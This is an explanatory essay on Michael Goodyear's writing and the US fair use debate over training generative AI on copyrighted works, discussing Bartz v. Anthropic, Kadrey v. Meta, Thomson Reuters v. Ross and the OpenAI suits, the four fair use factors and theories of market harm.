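# Michael Goodyear on Fair Use and the Training of Generative AI

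## The training question and what Goodyear has said about it

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write essays and song lyrics because their developers trained them on very large collections of text. Image and music generators learn in a similar way from pictures and recordings. Much of this material is under copyright, and developers have often copied it without permission or payment. In response, authors, musicians, artists, publishers and other creators had filed more than 90 copyright suits against AI companies by April 2026, according to Noti-Victor and Tang's *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance* (2026). The companies' main defence is fair use, which makes some unlicensed copying lawful under section 107 of the US Copyright Act.

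Michael P. Goodyear, an associate professor at New York Law School, studies how copyright and trademark law respond to new technology. He began at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, where he represented large social media and e-commerce platforms on the legal risks of what their users post, according to his Lawfare author page. His profile at the Engelberg Center, New York University's institute for innovation law, lists Meta, Alibaba, Samsung, eBay and Pinterest among the clients he advised. He then taught at New York University, where he was a fellow of the center from 2023 to 2025.

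### Why training raises a copyright question

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work. Anyone else who reproduces it infringes unless the owner has given a licence or a defence applies. A book stored on a developer's server is a reproduction even if no human reads it.

Developers make such copies at more than one stage. They first gather a dataset by downloading web pages, scanning books or taking collections that others have compiled. During training, software works through the dataset in small batches, making further copies, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the material well. Many developers later fine-tune the model by training it again on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

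Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that some models take months and millions of dollars to train while others take a weekend. Some developers sell access through an online service, while others release the model for anyone to download and modify. How a developer provides the model can matter in court. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to defend the copies it made itself. If it releases the model, a judge may also have to decide whether the downloaded file contains any of the works it was trained on.

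Another dispute is over how the developer obtained the works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued over the books Meta used to train its language models, arguing that fair use is unavailable to anyone who did not acquire the work lawfully. In their *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors*, four law professors (Sag, Said, Silbey and colleagues, 2025) replied that this confused the work with a particular copy of it. They reasoned that since owning a lawful copy does not give anyone the right to make more, lacking one should not rule out fair use. Their best precedent is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which a federal appeals court accepted Google's thumbnail images as fair use even though Google had made them from unauthorised copies on pirate sites. They said the file-sharing cases were different because people downloaded those files to enjoy them.

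Acquiring training material can cost a developer heavily even when the training itself does not. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, won a fair use ruling on training in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. It still paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), though the settlement sets no precedent.

### The four factors

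Courts decide fair use case by case, by weighing four factors that Congress wrote into the statute:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original;
- the nature of the work copied, since a novel gets stronger protection than a directory;
- the amount taken, compared with the work as a whole;
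- the effect of the use on the market for the work.

No single factor decides whether a use is fair, and a judge may find that some factors favor fair use while others weigh against it. On a quick reading, the second and third factors seem to weigh against training, because developers copy highly creative works such as novels, songs and photographs, and usually copy them whole.

Sag and his co-signatories think those two factors matter little once the purpose is transformative, and some court decisions support them. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a company had copied students' papers in full to check other papers for plagiarism. The court found fair use because the company's use had nothing to do with the papers' creative core, however creative they were. For the amount copied, the Supreme Court's test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) is whether the copying was reasonable in relation to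 its purpose. An image search engine, for example, would be of little use if it indexed only part of each picture.

The analogy is the weak point, because a language model trained on novels can produce fiction, whereas a plagiarism checker does not write term papers. A policy memo from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, makes this kind of objection. It argues that the older cases are distinguishable from generative AI and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* has weakened them anyway. If the analogy fails, the creative nature of the works and the copying of entire works weigh against fair use as they ordinarily would. Most of the argument about training therefore depends on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

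### Training and outputs

Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, distinguishes an "input" question and an "output" question that a lawsuit over generative AI can raise. The input question is whether a developer infringes by using copyright works to train a model. The output question is whether something the model later produces infringes the human-made works used to train it.

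The training question and the output question can have different answers. A developer might have a complete defence for its training and still run a service that generates images of Snoopy for customers who didn't ask for him. It is also possible for a model's outputs to copy nobody's expression even though its developer infringed on a huge scale in assembling the dataset.

It is also much easier to say who did the copying in training than in an output. The developer chose the training files, or the collection that contained them, and ran the software. With an output, the user typed a prompt and the developer built the system, but neither chose the infringing words or lines. Goodyear's proposal that the law treat the AI system itself as the infringer addresses that problem, which arises with outputs but not with training.

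The two questions overlap in the fair use analysis because a judge has to decide what the training copies were for. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* wanted the court to consider Meta's internal copying by itself. Sag and colleagues called that a legal error, arguing that the purpose of the copying was to build a tool that generates new material. They took no position on whether any particular output infringes.

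*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* comes closer to raising only the input question. Ross trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) explains that the tool wrote no new content, but the case gave a federal appeals court its first chance to rule on whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. That court, the Third Circuit, held in September 2026 that Ross's use was not fair use. The Rio Times reported that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling left open whether training generative AI is fair use.

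### Goodyear's statements

Fordham IP Institute's *31st Annual Intellectual Property Law and Policy Conference 2024* (2024) had one panel on artificial intelligence input and another on output and infringement. Goodyear was on the output panel, and his writing also emphasises output.

Goodyear's most direct statement about training is one paragraph of a short essay, *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Goodyear, 2024), published in the Fall 2024 issue of the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The essay begins with a hypothetical student, Shane, who asks Claude for love song lyrics, sets them to music and posts a recording on YouTube, unaware that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Goodyear then writes that copyright has become one of the most important legal challenges for tools like Claude because of how developers train them, rather than because of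 their output. More than two dozen pending cases, he writes, concern whether developers can lawfully train on copyrighted works without the creators' permission and without paying them. The answers "will shape a burgeoning AI industry", which forecasters expected to be worth $1.3 trillion by 2032.

Goodyear spends the rest of the essay on "another important question that few have asked", namely who should be liable when an AI system produces an infringing output.

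The paragraph is neutrally worded and easy to read too much into. Goodyear does not mention fair use or any of its four factors anywhere in the essay. He names none of the training suits, not even the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The only ruling on generative AI he discusses came from the Guangzhou Internet Court in China and concerned an output, an image that infringed the copyright in the Japanese superhero Ultraman. His remark about the size of the industry describes the stakes, and either side could use it. A developer would say that so much investment should not depend on licences, and an author would say that an industry of that size can afford to pay for its materials.

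Goodyear mentions training data once more, near the end of the essay, when he lists precautions that companies take against harmful outputs. One is to reduce the share of outputs that reproduce a particular piece of training data. This touches on memorisation, in which a model retains training material closely enough to repeat it. But Goodyear treats it there as a fault in outputs that a company can work to reduce, and draws no conclusion about whether the original copying was lawful.

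Goodyear's count of the lawsuits was soon out of date. Noti-Victor and Tang later counted more than 90, though they included creators' copyright suits against AI companies in general, while he counted cases about training. Even so, the litigation had clearly grown a great deal in about eighteen months.

Goodyear's longer articles also discuss generative AI, but they address different problems. In *Infringing Information Architectures*, Goodyear (2025) examines secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's infringement, for systems that store and share content. He proposes a framework based on intent and says courts could extend it to emerging systems, including generative AI and blockchain. In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear (2026) discusses synthetic images and recordings of real people. He notes that the person depicted might own the photographs an AI system used to make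 the fake, and that a deepfake might be a fair use. Both remarks concern a particular image and its sources, not the copying of millions of works to build the system.

Goodyear has no known position on whether training is fair use. Other copyright scholars have taken sides in court filings. In the *Ross* appeal, fifteen professors supported Thomson Reuters in Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025). Five others, including Pamela Samuelson and Rebecca Tushnet, called the trial judge's rejection of fair use "unsound", according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). Goodyear did not sign either brief or the professors' brief in *Kadrey*, but this is weak evidence of his views, since most copyright scholars did not sign them either.

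### What his premises imply

Goodyear's general account of copyright offers some guidance on training, though not a conclusion. In *Dignity and Deepfakes* he describes the law's main aim as encouraging new expressive works and giving the public access to them. Sag and colleagues begin with a similar concern for the public's access to knowledge and conclude in favor of fair use. But an author could begin with the aim of encouraging new works and argue that unpaid copying discourages people from writing. Goodyear acknowledges both concerns in *Infringing Information Architectures*, where he warns that overbroad protection, with damages of up to $150,000 for each infringement, can stifle innovation, and that reduced rights threaten the incentive to create. At that maximum, a developer liable for 100,000 books would owe $15 billion, which explains his worry about overbroad liability but doesn't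 settle whether the developer infringed.

Goodyear's reasons for sparing developers automatic liability for outputs apply only partly to training. One reason, given in the 2024 essay, is that a developer cannot foresee every prompt and response, which has little application to a dataset the developer assembled on purpose. Another is that heavy liability would deter new companies and entrench OpenAI and Meta. This might well extend to training, because the cost of licensing an entire dataset would fall hardest on small firms, but Goodyear has not drawn that inference himself. His 2022 theory of transformative use bears on training more directly, because it concerns the purpose of the copying, and much of the dispute depends on that purpose.

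## Transformative use: Goodyear's theory and the case of AI training

Goodyear published his theory of transformative use in 2022, between two court decisions that are central to the debate over AI training. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Google to copy millions of complete books because it used the copies for something other than reading. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that adding new meaning to a work does not by itself make the copying transformative. AI developers rely heavily on the Google decision, and copyright owners often cite *Warhol* in response.

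### Google's book scans

Google borrowed books from research libraries and scanned more than 20 million of them without asking the copyright owners. It built a search index from the scans. A user could enter a phrase, learn which books contained it and see up to three "snippets" from a book, each about an eighth of a page long. The Authors Guild and several authors sued Google.

Judge Pierre Leval, who had introduced the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that Google copied the books to give the public information about them, such as whether a term appears and how often. That purpose differs from a reader's, and Google could not achieve it without copying each book in full.

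The snippets were harder to justify because they showed the public the authors' words. Leval accepted them because of the limits Google had set. Google blocked one page in ten, for instance, and even a determined searcher could assemble no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. He still wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use".

Google's index is a standard example of non-expressive use, which means copying works to analyse them without passing their original expression on to a new audience. Developers say training is the same kind of copying. But the index helped people find existing books, while a generative model produces new text that people may read instead.

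### Warhol and the purpose of each use

In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could use her portrait of the musician Prince as the reference for one illustration. Warhol made fifteen more works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of these to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for the cover of a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing.

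The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for seven justices, looked instead at the use Goldsmith had challenged, the licence to Condé Nast. For that use, the photograph and the print had substantially the same purpose, since each was a portrait of Prince for a magazine story about him. The licence was also commercial, so the foundation needed a further reason for copying this photograph. Commenting on the photograph might have been one, but the foundation did not show that Warhol had done so. The Court took no position on whether Warhol had infringed by creating the prints.

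Sotomayor wanted to protect the owner's right over derivative works, meaning adaptations such as translations, sequels and films of novels. Most adaptations add new expression or meaning, and if that were enough to make a use transformative, the right would cover very little. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the ruling would stifle artists who build on earlier work.

Sotomayor's opinion in *Warhol* cited the Google decision with approval and did not overturn it. But *Warhol* made it harder to defend a technology as a whole, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A developer may therefore have to justify its training, its stored library and its finished product separately.

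### The argument of "Culture and Fair Use"

Goodyear (2022), in *Culture and Fair Use*, defends what he calls cultural adaptation, which means changing a work to reflect the norms of another racial or ethnic group and to address that group as an audience. One of his examples is an American film remade with Indian motifs and themes for Bollywood moviegoers. A year earlier he had proposed a special exception for such films in Indian law. He argues that existing US fair use law can accommodate at least some cultural adaptations, though he acknowledges that no court had decided the question.

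Goodyear begins by arguing that American copyright law fits some creative traditions badly. The law protects only works fixed in a tangible form, disfavours improvisation and is designed for works by a known author who is living or recently dead. Those rules suited European composers who wrote their music down, but Goodyear argues that the same rules left many minority artists with less pay and recognition, or with no protection. The music industry profited enormously from ragtime, blues and jazz and paid the Black musicians who created them very little.

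Goodyear also cites surveys in which Black and white Americans differ in the music they listen to, and box-office evidence that films succeed when they engage a particular community. The comedy *How to Be a Latin Lover*, for example, drew an audience that was 89% Latinx. These figures are group averages, and he notes that race does not dictate anyone's taste. He concludes that an artist who recontextualises a work for a different cultural market comments on the original and transforms it.

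This account of audiences also supports an argument about the fourth factor, the effect on the market. Goodyear observes that an American film might hold little appeal for a Bollywood moviegoer, and a viewer who would never have bought a ticket is not a lost sale. But the fourth factor also covers adaptations that the owner might license. A studio that sells Indian remake rights loses a fee if anyone can remake its film for free, even if no Indian viewer would have watched the original. Goodyear's own evidence also complicates the argument, because he reports that audiences are mixing and that far more people outside Latinx communities now listen to Latin music.

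Goodyear's final premise concerns whether copyright's primary purpose is to let authors profit or to encourage new works. He bases his case for adaptation on the second purpose, arguing that permitting cultural adaptations would lead to more works overall, and especially more works for and by minority artists.

### The theory after Warhol

*Warhol* weakens the inference that a work for a new audience has a new purpose. The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, which comes close to Goodyear's own definition of cultural adaptation. A translator needs the copyright owner's permission even though the translation reaches readers who could not read the original novel. A Bollywood remake of a romantic comedy entertains filmgoers just as the original did. A judge applying *Warhol* would probably find that the two films share a purpose,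 and would then ask why the director had to use the original.

Some adaptations have a good fair use defence. Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of a woman born into slavery. In 2001 a federal appeals court lifted an order blocking its publication, because Randall was attacking the original's portrayal of slavery and of Black people. She could not have done that without using the original. *Warhol* still allows this kind of defence, so Goodyear's theory still works for adaptations that criticise or comment on their source. It is much weaker for a remake that only changes the setting, cast and music to suit a new audience.

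### From adaptation to training

Goodyear is not known to have applied his theory to AI training, so any application is an inference from his premises. He defends an artist who adds new expression and shows the result to a new audience. A developer that copies a novel into a training dataset adds nothing to the novel, and no audience sees the copy.

The usual defence of training, non-expressive use, is nearly the opposite of Goodyear's. A developer that relies on it claims that the authors' expression does not reach a new audience, and would undercut that claim by also arguing that its model adapts their works for new audiences.

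The theory better fits someone who uses an AI system to make an adaptation. A director who uses a video generator to rework an American film for Nigerian viewers could make the same fair use argument as a director who uses a camera. Under *Warhol*, though, a good defence for that film would not excuse the developer's copying of millions of other works.

Goodyear's aim of encouraging new works can support either side, but his history of the recording industry mostly helps musicians. They could compare AI developers to the companies that grew rich on Black artists' innovations and paid them little. A developer could answer that its product lets many more people create songs, but more songs alone would not meet Goodyear's concern, since he wants more works both by and for minority artists.

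### Whether training is non-expressive

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University and a signatory of the professors' brief in *Kadrey*, developed the theory of non-expressive use long before ChatGPT. He applied it to training in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). He argues that copyright gives authors control over the communication of their original expression to the public, and that a machine that extracts patterns from a text communicates nothing. A model learns abstract things from most works, such as grammar, facts and genre conventions, and copyright protects none of these.

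Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, rejects this account in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025). She argues that developers copy books and songs for their expression, because a model learns to write well from the way good writers choose and arrange words. In the older technology cases, by contrast, Google copied books to help people find them, and the video game company Accolade, in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

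Those who agree with Sag can reply that learning from expression is different from republishing it. A linguist who counts the metaphors in a thousand novels also depends on the novelists' expression, but her results don't give readers the novels. This reply answers Charlesworth as long as the model keeps only general patterns. It fails for works the model has memorised, and Sag treats memorisation as a limit on his argument.

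Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, uses the history of AI training to defend it as fair use in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025). University researchers were training AI systems on copyrighted material long before companies sold chatbots, and the fair use statute lists research as an example of a favoured purpose. Lee argues that copying works to develop a new technology serves a different purpose from the one their authors had.

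An opponent could cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles. The court rejected fair use even though the copying was for research, in part because Texaco could have bought licences. Lee could reply that the scientists copied the articles to read them, as subscribers do, while a developer uses them to build something new. That difference is real, but it supports fair use more strongly for a laboratory experiment than for a paid service, because *Warhol* requires courts to consider separately what the developer does with the finished model.

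### The comparison with human learning

Many defenders of training compare it to reading, since novelists learn their craft from other people's novels and owe those authors nothing when they write their own. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, challenges the comparison in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2025). A developer has to make copies to train a model, whereas people do not make a legally relevant copy when they read and remember a book. Copyright law also gives human students no general right to make the copies they need for free. In 1996, for instance, a federal appeals court ruled against a copy shop that sold unlicensed course packs to university students.

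A developer can answer that this shows only that it should buy the books, since a student who has bought a novel pays no extra fee to learn from it. But buying a novel does not give the buyer the right to copy it, so a developer would still need fair use for the copies it makes in training. The comparison may explain why learning from books is socially valuable, but it does not show whether the copying is lawful.

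In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office rejected both the human-learning argument and the claim that training is inherently non-expressive. But it thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

A month later Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, accepted the comparison with human learning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors had sued over books that Anthropic used to train Claude. Alsup compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer and called the training "quintessentially transformative". He said that charging people each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing would be unthinkable. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if they had.

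Alsup then considered Anthropic's collection of books separately from the training. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. He held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a copy the company owned, saved space and made the text searchable. Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company.

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to use for training. Alsup held that building this library was not fair use. He also doubted that a company could justify downloading pirated books even if it immediately used them for training and then deleted them. He differs from Sag and his co-signatories in *Kadrey*, who thought the source of a copy should not rule out fair use.

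The case settled before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, which does not bind other judges. In *Kadrey*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative. But he criticized the comparison between training a model and teaching people to write, because one person with a model can produce competing works on a scale no student could.

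### The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was a dispute over Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise the legal points in a judicial opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. It hired LegalEase to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnotes.

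The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, declined to decide fair use before trial in 2023, but he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters in 2025 (Bibas, 2025). The law firm FKKS reported that he compared the memos with the headnotes himself, without an expert, reasoning that as a lawyer and judge he was an ordinary Westlaw user. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called Ross's technology "a decidedly niche application" and wrote that attention was shifting to what the ruling might mean for AI training more broadly.

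The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the 2,243 headnotes at issue were original enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and Ross executives hoped Westlaw customers would switch.

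Ross's strongest argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. In a passage quoted by TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an intermediate step and "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product with the same purpose. She therefore found the use "minimally transformative" at best.

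Ross also relied on the Google decision and on software cases such as *Sega*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the AI governance commentator Brinsa (2026), explains how the court distinguished them. Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them, whereas Ross meant to replace Westlaw. The software companies had to copy code to reach its unprotected functional parts. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". The second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual, but the other three favoured Thomson Reuters.

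The opinion discusses generative AI only briefly. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Ross's system was not generative, "meaning it would not create any new expression". The panel therefore did not have to decide whether producing new text would make training more transformative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nonetheless expected parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases.

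Reactions divided predictably. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, saw a warning for the whole generative AI industry. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which supports broad public access to writing, called the decision a disservice to fair use. The group also thought the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

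How far the reasoning applies will depend on the product. A company that trains a music generator on commercial recordings and sells the results as background music is in a position much like Ross's, because its product serves the same purpose as the recordings. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, since one customer may use it to debug software and another to write a detective story. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the major suits over generative AI are in California and New York.

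## Market harm: lost sales, lost licences and competing works

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found that training a language model on books is highly transformative, but they disagreed about which of an author's losses should count against it under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court called this factor the most important of the four. Judges applying it also ask what would happen to the market if everyone copied as the defendant did.

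Some losses never count as market harm. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court said copyright does not protect authors from a parody that destroys demand for a song, any more than from a savage theatre review. The harm that counts is substitution, where people take the defendant's version in place of the original. Lawyers in the AI cases disagree about what can be a substitute.

### Three kinds of harm

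Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), described three ways in which training might harm an author's market:

- The model reproduces the work, or something very close to it, and people read the output instead of buying the original.
- The developer trains on the work without a licence, so the author loses the fee.
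- The model produces works that copy none of the author's expression but compete for the same readers. This is market dilution.

Both sides accept that lost sales are a real harm and argue only about how often they happen. Treating lost licence fees as harm is open to an objection that lawyers call circularity. A developer owes a fee only if it needed permission, and the fair use defence decides whether it did. A judge who counts the missing fee as harm has therefore assumed that the use was not fair. Every unlicensed use involves an unpaid fee, even a critic's quotation from a novel in a review, so on this reasoning the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

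The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has still counted lost fees in some cases. In *Texaco*, it counted fees for photocopying licences from the Copyright Clearance Center. But in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), it let a publisher reproduce concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, and refused to count the lost fees because the use was transformative.

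Authors argue that the market for training licences is now as real as the market for photocopying licences was. In the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), authors suing OpenAI count more than 120 publicly disclosed agreements between AI companies and content providers. They put the industry's payments for books at well over $1 billion, including compensation for past training, and note that the Copyright Clearance Center itself now offers AI licences. The Copyright Alliance, in a brief supporting them, cites deals such as those between the New York Times and Amazon, and between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity.

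These deals show that developers will pay, but the argument about lost fees is still circular. A company may pay to avoid a lawsuit, or to get live news or paywalled archives that it would have to buy even if training were fair use. The licences help authors mainly if a judge first finds training closer to Texaco's photocopying than to the Grateful Dead book, so the argument depends heavily on the first factor. The Copyright Alliance answers that a transformative purpose does not settle fair use by itself. That is correct, but it is not a reason to count lost training fees as market harm.

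Sag and Chhabria also disagree about whether licensing could ever cover most training data in practice. Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, calls this impossible for material gathered from the whole internet, because finding and paying each owner would cost more than any single work is worth to the developer. Chhabria expected developers to find a way. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it found the logistics too difficult, partly because publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights. Chhabria thought publishers would soon negotiate for those rights. His prediction is more convincing for books, which publishers could license in bulk, than for web pages by hundreds of millions of people.

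### The same loss counted three ways

Suppose a novel sells 10,000 copies a year and its author earns $2 a copy. A developer trains a chatbot on the novel without buying a $500 licence. Sales then fall to 7,000 copies, which costs the author $6,000 a year.

In one version of the story, the chatbot reproduces whole chapters on request, and 3,000 people who would have bought the book read the chapters there instead. This is ordinary substitution, so all 3,000 lost sales count as market harm.

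In another version, the chatbot never repeats a line of the novel, but 3,000 readers buy AI-written novels in the same genre instead, and the author loses the same $6,000. A judge who requires copied expression would count none of this loss, while one who accepts dilution would count some of it. The second judge might not count all of it, because Chhabria compares the actual market with one in which developers train their models without copyrighted books. If a weaker model trained that way would have taken 2,000 of the sales anyway, the copying accounts for only the other 1,000.

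| Theory of harm | Chatbot recites chapters | Readers buy AI-written novels |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that replace the original | 3,000 copies ($6,000) | Nothing |
| Lost licence fee | $500, or nothing if the fee is circular | $500, or nothing if the fee is circular |
| Market dilution | Nothing further | 1,000 copies ($2,000) |

These sums are the author's loss, which is one consideration in deciding whether the copying was fair. They are not what the developer would owe, and if the copying was fair, the author receives nothing.

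### Why Meta won in *Kadrey*

The thirteen plaintiffs were mostly famous novelists, and Meta had downloaded their books from pirate sites to train its Llama language models. Because Chhabria found the training highly transformative, they needed a decisive win on the fourth factor. They argued that they had lost sales and licence fees, and failed on both. Neither side's expert found that Llama could reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Chhabria rejected the claim for licence fees as circular and said it made no difference whether a licensing market existed.

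Chhabria thought dilution was a much better argument. A reader who buys a machine-written romance novel instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other, and "indirect substitution is still substitution". Earlier fair use cases usually compared an original with a single later work, which could displace only a limited number of sales. A language model can produce "literally millions of secondary works" in a fraction of the time it took to write the originals. Meta cited *Sega* and replied that competition from works that copy nothing is legitimate. He answered that Accolade's games had gained nothing from Sega's creative expression, whereas Llama writes better because it trained on the authors' prose.

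He expected some authors to suffer more than others. AI-written mysteries would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable to competition from AI than literary novels, since their readers mostly want information.

The plaintiffs had barely raised dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, and later referred briefly to an expert's discussion of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales after the release of Llama 3. Nothing in the record showed that Llama could write such books, that they competed with the plaintiffs' books, or how many sales they took. The plaintiffs also had no evidence of how much worse Llama would have been without copyrighted books. Chhabria ruled for Meta but conceded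 that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

In his 2022 account of cultural markets, Goodyear wrote that a work for a different audience may take no sales from the original. That point would support Chhabria's demand for proof that the books compete. But Goodyear was writing about individual adaptations, and his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay deals with outputs that infringe. He has no known position on training fees or on harm from large numbers of works that copy no one's expression.

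### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, has a much larger record before him in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The news plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. A group of book authors is also suing on behalf of a proposed class, together with the Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers. Sag notes that Stein's ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

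The publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles. The authors' motion covers 194 books. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs challenge the downloading of books from the pirate site Library Genesis separately from the training. They also want Microsoft held liable for infringement that they say it profited from and could have stopped.

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the authors and five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed.

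The evidence so far favours OpenAI on whether ChatGPT's outputs replace the original works. In its motion against the authors, OpenAI (2026) says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, fewer than one in a million, repeated text from their books. The authors' expert made more than 5.3 million attempts to extract text and got three passages longer than 300 words, all from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 words, about 0.6% of the book. In the newspapers' case, PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. These are the defendant's own counts, but the plaintiffs would need much higher ones to show that people read their work in ChatGPT instead of buying it.

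The evidence on dilution is less clear. OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that training on a book does not harm that book in particular, but weak evidence against dilution, because a flood of AI-written thrillers would reduce sales of thrillers in both groups. The comparison also left out some books with low sales, the kind Chhabria thought most vulnerable.

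Leonard also checked whether the authors' sales fell after OpenAI launched its products and found no systematic decline. This is a better test of dilution, though the plaintiffs are well-known writers whose readers look for them by name.

OpenAI says the authors have offered no sales analysis of their own. The authors respond that they don't need one, because OpenAI must prove its defence and a judge may infer harm. They cite *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which the Second Circuit found harm without sales data where a website gave readers free copies of entire books. Chhabria had considered that case and thought harm was much easier to infer there, since a free copy of a book obviously competes with the book. Stein must follow *Hachette*, but he can agree with Chhabria about how far it extends.

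The authors also cite OpenAI's internal documents as evidence that it built its models to write competing books. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found no sign that Meta had such a purpose, but said that having one could change the analysis of the first factor. If Stein accepts the authors' reading of the documents, *Kadrey* will help OpenAI less than it appears to.

### The opposing briefs

Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that outsiders filed 56 briefs in the case. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither side. At least 44 discuss dilution.

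The Justice Department supported OpenAI on September 1. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had taken a side in the AI training suits, and its brief is only advisory. The department's lawyers argue in the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that training is a separate use from anything the model later produces, and that it cannot replace a newspaper article because it shows the public nothing. They call Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed" and add that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which might be the only ones able to pay.

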